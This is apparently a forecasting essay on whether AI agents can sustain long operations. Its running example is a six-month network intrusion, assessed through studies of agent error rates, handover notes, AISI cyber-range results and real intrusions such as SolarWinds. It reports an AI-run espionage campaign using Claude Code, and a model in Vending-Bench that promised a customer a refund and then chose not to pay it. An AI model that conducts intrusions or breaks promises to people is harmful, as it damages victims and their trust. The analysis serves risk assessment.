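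That last assumption matters most for a forecaster who wants to split an operation into shorter tasks. Zhao points out that the results could mean either that agents get worse as they work or that longer tasks are harder from the start, by more than their extra length would suggest. If agents get worse as they work, starting afresh every ten hours could help. If longer tasks are harder from the start, a ten-hour piece of a 1,000-hour intrusion might be much harder than one of METR's ten-hour tasks, and a fresh start would not make it easier.

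### Making one task longer

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to test agents on the same task at several lengths. A few have done so with simple artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake. Its accuracy on each new step also fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate can't explain the result.

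Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older or smaller models on four kinds of task. In one, a model had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each link. At a constant hazard rate, doubling the length of the chain should square the success rate:

| Model | Success at 8 links | Predicted success at 16 links | Actual success at 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
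| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |

All three did worse than a constant failure rate predicts. Their success rates are all multiples of a fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts at each length, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain. Across all four kinds of task, a constant failure rate fit the results better than either of Mittal's two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

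Guo, Wu and Yiu found a milder rise in the error rate when models solved rearrangement puzzles without tools (*The Deterministic Horizon*, 2026). GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten moves and 34% of those that needed 30, where a constant error rate per move would predict 47%. They modelled the chance of a mistake as growing by about a tenth of a percentage point with each move. But puzzles with longer solutions are also harder to plan, which could explain part of the rise. Models were right 76 to 94% of the time with tools and 17 to 42% without, so the rise may matter less for agents that can hand exact calculations to a program.

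A rising error rate can also come from one part of the work while the rest stays reliable. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model, processed 400 records in a row, and for each one had to update a counter, add two numbers and notice whether the record had appeared before. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and errors in processing the current record rose little, if at all. Mistakes in recognising repeated records rose from 0.2% to 1.1% of steps after step 200. But the model was no worse late in the task at spotting a repeat from 5 or 40 steps earlier. It missed more repeats overall because the task became harder, with some of the later repeats coming from 150 or 300 steps back. A copy that had never seen the early records would do even worse on these. The model also began to mistake new records for old ones.

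In another experiment, failures came early. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b computed a digital fingerprint of a text through 196 tool calls, each depending on earlier ones. With one provider, 34 runs produced an answer and 21 of the answers were right, about what one fatal mistake every 400 calls would produce. Another 71 runs produced no answer, and nearly half of those stopped within the first 24 calls. Altogether, about a third of the runs ended in the first eighth of the procedure, compared with the 18% or so that a constant hazard rate would have ended by then. But some of these were abandoned development runs, and others probably stopped because the setup had removed the model's earlier reasoning. The apparent fall in the hazard rate may therefore come from mixing good setups with bad ones.

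Current models also do worse on tasks with more steps. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems write programs that simulate 3D worlds. In Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell much less in OpenAI's Codex, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found, across 23,392 runs, that reliability falls more than proportionally as task complexity, which includes duration, increases. Both papers compare different tasks at different lengths, so neither can show that agents get worse during a task.

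### After the first mistake

Sinha and colleagues also tested why accuracy falls. They replaced a model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes and measured the model's accuracy at step 100. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the model did. They attribute this to training, which teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and after a history full of mistakes the likely continuation is another mistake.

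The difference between a first mistake and later ones is important for forecasters. If a single mistake is fatal, the hazard rate depends only on runs with no earlier mistakes. In those runs, small models were still less accurate at step 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. A large model could therefore have an almost constant hazard rate over 100 steps and still get much worse after its first mistake. That decline matters when an agent has to recover from mistakes, as it would in almost any real operation.

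Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at step 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each step without referring to those answers. In a separate test in which models had to do many additions before giving one answer, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. If the error rate was constant, that is about one error in 10,000 additions. The leading agents of late 2026 all reason before answering, so Sinha and colleagues' best-known finding may no longer apply to them directly. But a model that ignores its earlier answers can still work from a wrong file or assumption left over from an earlier step.

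Inherited errors remain common in longer work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis over many turns, attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's to problems specific to long tasks. The largest group is steps that were correct in themselves but used an earlier wrong result. In Serval's experiment, a counter given a false value stayed wrong in all 20 runs. When Serval put the true value before each new record, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

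These delays make it hard to say when an agent failed. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original fault typically came 18% of the way through, but two-thirds of the run then passed before the failure became visible. The hazard rate would therefore appear to rise if we counted visible failures and to fall if we counted original faults. But the early faults don't prove that the rate falls. Wang and colleagues recorded the first fault behind each failure, and the first fault would also typically come at about 18% if faults occurred at a constant rate of just under four per run.

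Whether a fresh start helps depends on what the new copy receives. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the earlier history reduced the effect of past mistakes on models that don't reason before answering. But when Mittal replaced the history with a summary of the current state, success fell faster as tasks got longer than it did when the models kept the full history. A handover has to remove the mistakes and keep the useful information, and an agent that could reliably tell them apart would need a fresh start less.

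### Twenty-five tasks of 40 hours

The shape of the curve can make a large difference to the intrusion. Suppose that a forecaster splits the 1,000 hours into 25 tasks of 40 hours, with no retries, and that an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. On METR's log-logistic curve, that fixes β at ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. For an even chance of completing all 25 tasks independently, the agent must succeed at each with a probability of 0.5^(1/25), or 97.3%. The odds of success on each task are then about 35.6 to 1, so:

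(h / 40)^0.86 = 35.6, which gives h ≈ 2,500 hours

To complete the chain, an agent therefore needs a 50% horizon two and a half times the 1,000 hours needed to complete the intrusion as one task, because under METR's curve each new task might be one that the agent can't do.

The 2,500-hour figure is uncertain, partly because it depends heavily on the slope. Zhao's fits imply that GPT-5's 80% horizon is 29% of its 50% horizon in the older release, while Claude Opus 4.6's is only 10% in the newer one. The chain would need a horizon of about 1,000 hours with GPT-5's slope and about 14,000 hours with Claude Opus 4.6's.

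The type of curve matters too. A Weibull curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons would require about 3,900 hours. Ord notes that the 99% horizon on Hamilton's Weibull curves is a twentieth of the one on METR's. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data. More data would help, but METR says that measuring 99% horizons would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The calculation also needs success rates for 40-hour tasks, which are longer than any in the data behind these curves.

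The assumption of independence may matter most. The 25 tasks would belong to one operation against one network, so an agent that could do the first would be more likely to be able to do the rest. If all 25 were equally hard for the agent, Zhao's formula, extended from two runs to 25, would give a required horizon of 40 × 25^(1/k) hours, where k is the shape parameter. At a constant hazard rate (k = 1), that is 1,000 hours, the same as for a single task. With k = 2, close to Zhao's estimates for several leading models, it is 200 hours.

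The stages of a real intrusion would probably fall between these cases, since they need different skills but share a target and a plan. An agent with a 500-hour horizon would be either well short of what the chain requires or well past it, depending on how well the difficulty of one stage predicts the difficulty of the next.

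## What must be remembered and kept consistent between steps

Starting a fresh copy of an agent every ten hours helps only if the copy learns what it needs from the earlier work. The checkpoint formula assumes that it does. It counts a task as finished once the result passes a check, but a correct result can be useless to someone who doesn't know what else depends on it. Work is coherent when each part fits what came before, and for that four kinds of information have to reach the next worker:

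- facts learned, including which attempts failed
- the plan and the reasons for it
- changes already made to the environment
- commitments to other people, such as promises, deadlines and anything a later worker must not contradict

Facts are usually easy to write down, but people often leave out the reasons for a decision because they seem obvious at the time. A builder who reads "order from the second supplier" can place the next order. But if that supplier raises its prices, the builder needs to know whether the first was rejected because it was too expensive or because it kept missing deliveries.

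A worker can often see changes to the environment without any notes. A new programmer, for example, can read the code to find out what it does. But looking can be risky, as when an intruder re-examines a network to learn what an earlier copy did and gives the defenders another chance to notice it. Commitments are harder to reconstruct because they consist partly of what other people expect.

The chance of a conflict between tasks depends on how many earlier tasks each one depends on. Suppose a job has a hundred tasks, and any two that depend on each other have a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unnoticed conflict. If each task depends only on the one before it, there are 99 such pairs, and the job has a 91% chance of containing no conflict. If every task depends on all the earlier ones, there are 4,950 pairs, and the chance falls to 0.7%. Dividing the second job into smaller tasks could make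 a conflict more likely, because doubling the number of tasks roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

### The handover test

A forecaster can test a proposed division by imagining that a stranger takes over at a checkpoint. The stranger has the right skills and the notes, but has never seen the work and can't question the person who did it. If the stranger could continue without losing much time or repeating much of the work, the job can be divided at that point. Otherwise, the checkpoint falls inside a part that can't be divided.

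A security team might have to check 10,000 systems for one known flaw. Someone who stops halfway leaves a list of the systems checked and the flaws found, which someone new can use to continue within minutes. The whole search might take months of labour, but the longest part that can't be divided is a single check.

Building software to a specification requires a much longer handover. The stranger has to learn how the program is organised, why its designers chose that structure and which faults remain. Nearly all of this can be written down, and the specification describes what the finished program should do. Catching up may take days, but the stranger can then run tests to check whether a change has broken something.

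A long campaign against people who react is harder to hand over. When a lawyer spends six months negotiating a settlement, the file may contain every letter and offer, but not the lawyer's sense that the other side's deadline is a bluff. That sense may be tacit knowledge, which a person can use without being able to write it down. The other side may also behave differently once a new negotiator arrives. Law firms do replace negotiators, so a handover need not ruin the case, but even an excellent file won't include everything the first lawyer knew.

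The intrusion combines these kinds of work. Reconnaissance mostly produces facts, which a stranger can read in notes. The notes can also list the changes made while securing lasting access and spreading through the network. But once the defenders react, the operator has to judge what they know and what they will do next, and some of that judgment may be hard to write down. A forecaster could therefore reasonably divide the first 100 hours into short tasks and still treat the last 200 as one task.

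### Handovers from an agent to itself

An agent needs good notes even when it works alone. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, so on a long job the agent has to summarise or store what no longer fits. Agents can use tens of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, on a task that takes a person 16 hours. At 20 million tokens per 16 hours, the 1,000-hour intrusion would take about 1.25 billion. A context window of a million tokens would hold only about a thousandth of that at once. Even if a forecaster counts the intrusion as one task, the agent would have to do it in many stretches, relying in each on notes from earlier ones.

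Training may not prepare models well for this. If developers train a model only on tasks that fit inside one context window, it gets no reward for leaving notes that would be useful later.

How agents store their notes also matters. Suppose the last of the intrusion's hundred tasks requires a fact from the first, and each copy rewrites the notes for the next with a 99% chance of keeping that fact. The fact then has a 37% chance of surviving all 99 handovers. If the copies instead add to an archive that nobody rewrites, and the last copy has a 99% chance of finding the fact there, the number of handovers makes no difference, although the last copy has to know that the fact is worth looking for.

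A fresh copy has an advantage over a human stranger because it has the same training as the copy that wrote the notes. It will probably read an ambiguous sentence as the writer meant it, but it may also share the writer's blind spots and fail to notice that something important is missing.

### A million moves with little to remember

Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved with their MAKER system, is very long but requires almost no memory. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. For each move, MAKER gave fresh copies of the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move. Each copy had to return one move and the resulting position, and MAKER passed the winning answer to the next step.

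A Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks has about 3.5 billion possible positions, so a computer can store any of them in four bytes, no matter how many moves have been made. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed stable as they added disks and the puzzle took more moves. A forecaster would expect this when the handover between steps contains everything that matters.

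The researchers designed the split themselves. Copies of the model checked one another by voting. The researchers could also check the result exactly, because the strategy determines every correct move in advance.

Voting works only if the copies make different mistakes. When the researchers tested the model twice on 10,000 random moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run, a few moves were unusually error-prone for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format. The model tended to get caught in confused loops of reasoning in long answers, so those over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

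The method also depends on very short tasks. If each copy makes one error per thousand moves, the researchers' cost formula implies that giving it 1,000 moves at a time would nearly double the cost of solving the puzzle. Giving it 10,000 would multiply the cost by about 15,000, because two copies would hardly ever produce the same correct sequence.

*LEAD* (2026) includes a similar method among its baselines, in which each copy of the model sees only the current position. This stops earlier confusion from spreading through the model's reasoning. But if a copy receives a position that is wrong but legal, it has no history that could reveal the mistake. An agent taking over an intrusion from short notes would have the same problem if the notes were plausible but wrong.

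Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between carrying out a plan and having the insight to make one, and their main experiment tested only the first. In a preliminary experiment with a more general version of MAKER, agents broke the multiplication of large numbers into simpler problems and voted on the proposed breakdowns. The results were promising, but the rules for breaking down multiplication are well known. The researchers leave open whether some important problems can't be broken down into simpler ones, or would take too much computing power to break down.

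### Software built over many sessions

Agents had to pass far more information to each other to build the C compiler and web browser that Cotra cited. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write the compiler, which translates C code into processor instructions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

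Each session began with no memory of the earlier ones. The agents left progress notes for later sessions and claimed jobs by adding files to a shared folder. They chose those jobs themselves, so nobody had to plan 2,000 sessions in advance. Carlini designed the checks, which used large collections of existing test programs to show the agents which parts of the compiler still failed.

This arrangement stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. The kernel was one large job, so all 16 agents ran into the same fault and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, build most of the kernel and left only a random selection of files to the agents' compiler, so different agents could find and fix different faults. The job could be divided after all, but a person had to work out how, and the method needed a working compiler for comparison, whereas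 an intruder has no finished copy of its operation to compare with.

Even with good notes and tests, new features and fixes often broke working parts of the compiler towards the end of the project.

For the browser, AI agents did more of the planning. In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, ran hundreds of agents for about a week, and they wrote more than a million lines of code. In earlier trials, agents of equal rank had coordinated through a shared file, but twenty of them did only as much work as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. They also avoided difficult jobs. Cursor got better results by making some agents planners and others workers, with another agent judging after each round whether to continue. People chose these roles, and the agents decided how to divide the work. Cursor's checks seem to have been weaker than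 Carlini's, since some outside developers reported that the code it first published did not compile.

### Running a business for a year

A business has to deal with customers and suppliers every day, unlike a program under construction. In Vending-Bench, a simulation that Andon Labs published in February 2025, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. The agent orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. It has to organise the work itself, and often has to wait for later sales to learn whether a decision was good.

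The best model in the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and unsold stock. The one person who tried the simulation finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended at $476, less than it had started with. Every model had runs that failed, for example after the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

The evidence that forgetting caused the failures is mixed. The agents had a notepad and a database, and Andon Labs found no clear link between the failures and when the context window filled up. Some failures began with a false belief, such as that goods had arrived when they hadn't, which even a perfect memory would have preserved.

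Later models did much better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a second version, which lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to overcharge. The previous best model, Gemini 3 Pro, had averaged about $5,500. Claude Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, although it remembered the promise. An agent can therefore have a reliable memory and still behave inconsistently towards other people, who may stop trusting it.

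These results make it more plausible that an agent can pursue one goal through months of simulated events. They are weaker evidence that it could do so during an intrusion, because a supplier who overcharges is still willing to trade, while a defender wants to end the operation.

### Judgment when feedback is slow or unclear

METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations in the November tests useful, but models are getting better at designing them. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The speed of improvement is hard to estimate. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR had few judgment tasks and that most of the human times in its new set are estimates. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks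 to stay hard to establish.

A checkpoint helps less when the reviewer is poor at telling good work from bad. Suppose half of an agent's drafts are good. If a test passes every good draft and catches 90% of the bad ones, 91% of the drafts it accepts are good. If a reviewer instead accepts 70% of the good drafts and 40% of the bad ones, only 64% of the accepted drafts are good. Adding more copies of the same reviewer won't help much if they all judge drafts the same way.

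Slow feedback is a problem even for a reviewer with good judgment. An agent that chooses the wrong kind of lasting access at hour 200 of the intrusion may find out only when the final stage begins at hour 800, even though checkpoints every ten hours give it earlier feedback on most decisions.

People face the same delays. An experienced person can sometimes recognise a bad plan early because they have seen similar plans fail. Developers would have to give a model comparable experience, which is difficult when it takes months to find out whether each attempt worked.

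### Other reasons why long tasks fail

Poor judgment could explain much of the trouble agents have with long tasks, even if they remember everything. A 15-minute programming job may be a simple bug fix, and whoever sets it can say exactly what counts as success. An eight-hour job usually involves design choices. A month's work may involve finding out what a client wants or writing code that other people can maintain. If agents are bad at making these judgments, they will fail more often as tasks get longer.

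Longer tasks may also require more specialised expertise. Many of METR's longer tasks are problems in cryptography or machine learning that require practical know-how. Current models know a great deal about both fields, so a lack of expertise probably explains few of their failures on METR's tasks. It may explain more failures in fields with less training material.

Agents may also manage time poorly. An agent can write a short function with little planning, but to get the best result from an eight-hour machine-learning experiment, it has to divide its time and computing power among several ideas. Models often misjudge how long they have been working, and they tend to persist with failing approaches.

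Training may contribute to all these weaknesses. Short tasks are easier to create, and a company can train a model on more of them with the same computing power, so models probably get much less practice at long work. They may also behave less reliably when a run is far longer than those in their training, or when their own earlier mistakes mislead them.

Whether dividing the work would help depends on which explanation is right:

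| Why the agent fails | Would a fresh copy with good notes do better? |
|---|---|
| It has lost information | Yes, if the notes contain the information |
| Its earlier mistakes mislead it | Yes, if the notes leave the mistakes out |
| It lacks expertise | No, because the copy lacks it too |
| It has poor taste | No, and it may also divide the work badly |
| It manages time badly | Partly, if somebody else sets a limit for each task |

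Researchers could test this by stopping agents halfway through a long task and giving the remaining half to fresh copies, with notes from a person who had done the first half well. If the copies succeeded much more often than the original agents, the originals probably failed because of lost information or earlier mistakes. If the copies did no better, the second half would probably be too hard for the model however it began. Serval's counter experiment was a very small version of this test, in which supplying the correct value let all 20 runs recover.

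Agents also fail at tasks so short that they are unlikely to lose track of them. Faisal reports that Naam put the horizon for real work, at 80% success, at about nine minutes of human work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Agents may fail at such tasks because they lack expertise or taste, or because they were never given information that every employee knows. The remedy for missing information is better notes, as it is when a fresh copy takes over in the middle of a long task.

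Memory also poorly explains why models can do much longer tasks in some kinds of work than in others. A model has the same context window whether it writes a program or operates a computer by looking at the screen, yet METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating the computer. Poor perception is a more likely cause. In the intrusion, better notes could make the early stages easier to divide, but they would not help a model tell whether defenders who have changed their behaviour suspect anything.

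## What network-attack tests and real intrusions show

The six-month intrusion example and the hours assigned to its stages are invented. But researchers now test agents on complete simulated attacks, and investigators have published timelines of several long, real attacks.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, counts an attack both as one task and as many. Its *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a complete attack as something that can take an expert weeks or months, and each step as an "atomic task" on a single problem. But Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models that do well on separate tasks commonly fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan, or repair their own errors. A forecaster who wants to know whether a model can complete a whole chain of steps therefore has to look at tests of whole chains.

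Network-attack tests take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built to test attack skills safely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has built several.

### Thirty-two steps in twenty hours

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete all the steps. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps, and did not finish in any of its ten attempts.

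*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the range as a single long task and groups its steps into nine milestones for scoring. A forecaster could equally treat it as 32 tasks averaging just under 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. On METR's curve with β = 1, it should complete the range 38% of the time if the range counts as one 20-hour task. If the range counts as 32 independent tasks, the model should complete each one about 95% of the time and all of them about 20% of the time.

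Neither prediction fits ten failures well. Ten failures in a row would happen about 1% of the time at a 38% success rate, and about 11% of the time at 20%. The chain count did somewhat better, but this is weak evidence because METR's interval for this model's horizon is very wide and based mostly on software tasks. Some runs may also have ended because the budget ran out, since AISI found that models got further the more text they could process.

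The time a person would need is also uncertain. In their 2026 paper describing the range, Folkerts and colleagues estimated 14 hours. They also estimated that a run reaching step 22 had covered only about six of those hours, so a model that completes two-thirds of the steps may have done less than half of the work. Their estimates imply that a person takes an average of about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten.

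Cooling Tower, another AISI range, shows even more clearly that the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. It simulates an attack on an industrial plant in only seven steps, but Claude Mythos Preview couldn't finish it in April because the model got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

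If The Last Ones counts as one 20-hour task, three successes in ten attempts imply a horizon of about nine hours, and six in ten imply 30 hours. The improvement from one version of the model to the other could be much smaller than this, because ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65% in the first case and from 26 to 88% in the second. Results from one test network also can't show how a model would do on other networks of the same size.

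The runs provide some evidence about memory. Agents could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the software running them summarized earlier text to make room for more. An agent that finished a long run this way worked partly from its own summaries, much as a fresh copy would work from notes.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed its design. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones, which includes a deliberately weak route for models to find. Zero Energy has no such route.

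AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. The running times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026):

| Model | Successful runs | Median running time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
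| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

These are running times, and the published accounts give no human times for comparison. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference.

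A forecaster can still work out what the result would imply for any given human time. Twelve successes in twelve runs make it fairly safe to assume a true success rate of at least 78%, or odds of about 3.5 to 1. On METR's curve with β = 1, the model's horizon for this kind of work would then be at least 3.5 times the human time. If a skilled person needed 20 hours, as in The Last Ones, the horizon would be at least 70 hours. If the horizon were 27 hours, the figure METR reported for the best public models, a person would have to finish the range in less than eight hours. That seems short for a network that AISI expected to challenge models for some time, though a harder network doesn't have to take longer to attack. Either the best models are better at this work than METR's figure implies, or human time is a poor measure of its difficulty.

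How the models succeeded also partly answers the objection to the chain count that somebody has to divide the work. AISI gave them only an objective. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Greenblatt's agents had been poor at finding good ideas in March, but these newer models found workable ones for many hours without a manager. Quick feedback probably helped, since an attempt to reach a system usually either clearly succeeds or clearly fails.

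### The stages that the ranges test

The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking, so the results don't show what the public versions will do. Zero Energy had automated protection, but nobody watched the network or responded to attacks. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no login details, they in effect started with a foothold in the network. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

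AISI describes the results as a lower bound, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a person guiding it might have improved them. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

Set against the stages of the six-month intrusion, the two ranges cover the following:

| Stage | Human time in the example | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
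| Reconnaissance | 100 hours | Tested | Tested |
| First entry | 100 hours | Assumed | Largely bypassed through the setup error |
| Securing lasting access | 200 hours | Tested for hours at most | Not tested |
| Spreading through the network | 400 hours | Tested | Tested |
| Final objective | 200 hours | Stealing data | Controlling the research systems |

The stages that both ranges test share names with stages that make up 700 of the example's 1,000 hours. But a person could finish all of The Last Ones in about 20 hours, so each of its stages is far smaller than the matching stage in the example. A model that spreads through a small network in an afternoon may still lose track of a large one.

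The absence of defenders matters more than the size. Because nobody responds, both ranges come close to the most favourable case calculated earlier, in which no caught failure ends the operation. In The Last Ones, setting off a security alert carried no penalty.

Adding a human security team would make the tests more realistic, but defenders will have AI too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that tests of attack skills alone leave out whatever help AI gives defenders. AISI's next version of Zero Energy will separately test an attacker outside the network and one that already has a foothold. This should help show which stage is hardest, but a run of a day or two still won't show whether an agent can keep its access for months.

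### Years of access and weeks of work

Most real intrusions don't last for months either. In those that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median time from the first sign of the intruder to discovery was 11 days. That figure excludes undiscovered intrusions, and criminals who demand a ransom lower it by announcing themselves. The long cases mostly involve spies, or states preparing for a conflict.

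Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, carried out one of the longest intrusions. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners reported that the group had kept access to some American networks for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure in a crisis. After gaining access, the intruders did little except study the network, which the agencies took as a sign that they wanted to keep their access rather than use it immediately. In one case, they took the same kind of account data twice in nine months, perhaps because the first set would go out of date.

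Five years of full-time work would be about 10,000 hours. If the operators spent one ten-hour session a month on a network, they would work 600 hours in 60 sessions. Nobody outside the group knows the real number of hours, but the agencies' description fits monthly sessions much better than full-time work.

An operator who returns after a month-long pause has to rely on notes or a fresh look at the network, and over five years some of the original operators have probably moved to other jobs. An AI system would not need to keep one copy running through the quiet periods if it had accurate notes and a trigger to return at the right moment. Long pauses therefore support counting upkeep as a chain of short tasks, although each extra month gives defenders more time to find the intruder.

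Calendar time can also make an operation look smaller than it was. In the SolarWinds operation, which US agencies attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, intruders reached the American software company's customers through its own updates. SolarWinds first traced the intruders to September 4, 2019, but later investigation found signs of them from January of that year. They ran a trial from September 12 to November 4. On February 20, 2020, they inserted the code that customers would receive, and in June they removed it from the company's systems. SolarWinds learned of the attack that December.

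The operators may have used the 108 days between the end of the trial and the next stage to prepare tools on their own computers, where SolarWinds could not see them. Up to 18,000 customers installed the affected software, but the White House counted only nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies that the intruders went on to compromise. Choosing and compromising those targets took work that the timeline of events at SolarWinds doesn't include.

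One person working full-time would put in about 2,500 hours over the 15 months from September 2019 to December 2020. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in 2021 that the company's analysis pointed to more than 1,000 engineers. If each worked on the operation for only one week, the total would be 40,000 hours, or 20 work-years. Smith gave no breakdown, and Microsoft was one of the victims, so it had some reason to stress the attack's scale. But even a tenth of that labour would exceed one person's 2,500 hours. It would also be a mistake to treat the whole operation as a single task, since each member of such a team could have done only a small part of it.

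### How attack groups share the work

The best official evidence on how intrusions are staffed comes from criminal charges. In 2018 the US Justice Department charged 12 officers of Russia's military intelligence service over the theft and release of Democratic Party documents in 2016. According to the indictment, one unit broke into the networks and a second helped release the documents. Within them, different officers supervised the work, developed tools, chose targets or monitored what the tools collected.

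In 2013, Mandiant described a similar pattern in a Chinese group it called APT1. The group kept access to victims' networks for an average of 356 days and in one case for almost five years. Mandiant estimated that the group needed dozens and perhaps hundreds of operators, backed by linguists, tool developers and people who passed requests and stolen information between the operators and their clients.

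Both groups divided their work by speciality, but as with the engineers at an aircraft manufacturer, that doesn't show that a stranger could take over after ten hours.

Criminal markets suggest that an operation can often be divided after first entry. In a 2023 paper on ransomware, the NCSC and Britain's National Crime Agency described access brokers, who break into networks and sell the access to other criminals. The buyer may never have worked with the seller and receives little beyond the access and a description of the victim, but can continue the operation from there.

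Leaked chat logs from Conti, a ransomware group, show how the later stages can become routine. The journalist Brian Krebs found in 2022 that Conti had between 65 and just over 100 salaried staff, who worked staggered five-day weeks so that somebody was always available. Attacks continued despite high turnover. But Conti's staff were repeating a familiar job, and most of what a new employee had to learn applied to every victim. In a patient intrusion into one well-defended network, much of what an operator learns is specific to that network.

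No similar market is publicly known for intrusions in which the attacker is partway through responding to defenders. A buyer would have trouble judging what the defenders already knew. The evidence for handovers is therefore strongest for the early stages and weakest for this one, which had seemed the hardest to divide.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of a hacking campaign in which an AI did most of the work. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

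Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Several copies of Claude worked on different parts of the operation, in stages from reconnaissance through spreading and data collection to writing reports. People chose the targets, built the software that directed the agents, and stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. They decided whether to move from reconnaissance to an active attack, whether to use stolen login details to go further, and which data to take.

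In Anthropic's illustrations of this pattern, the AI worked for one to six hours at a time, then a person spent two to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Six 20-minute reviews would total two hours per campaign, far less than the 130 hours assumed earlier for the leader of the six-month intrusion. But the two hours exclude the time people spent choosing targets and building the system, and the campaigns were much shorter than that intrusion.

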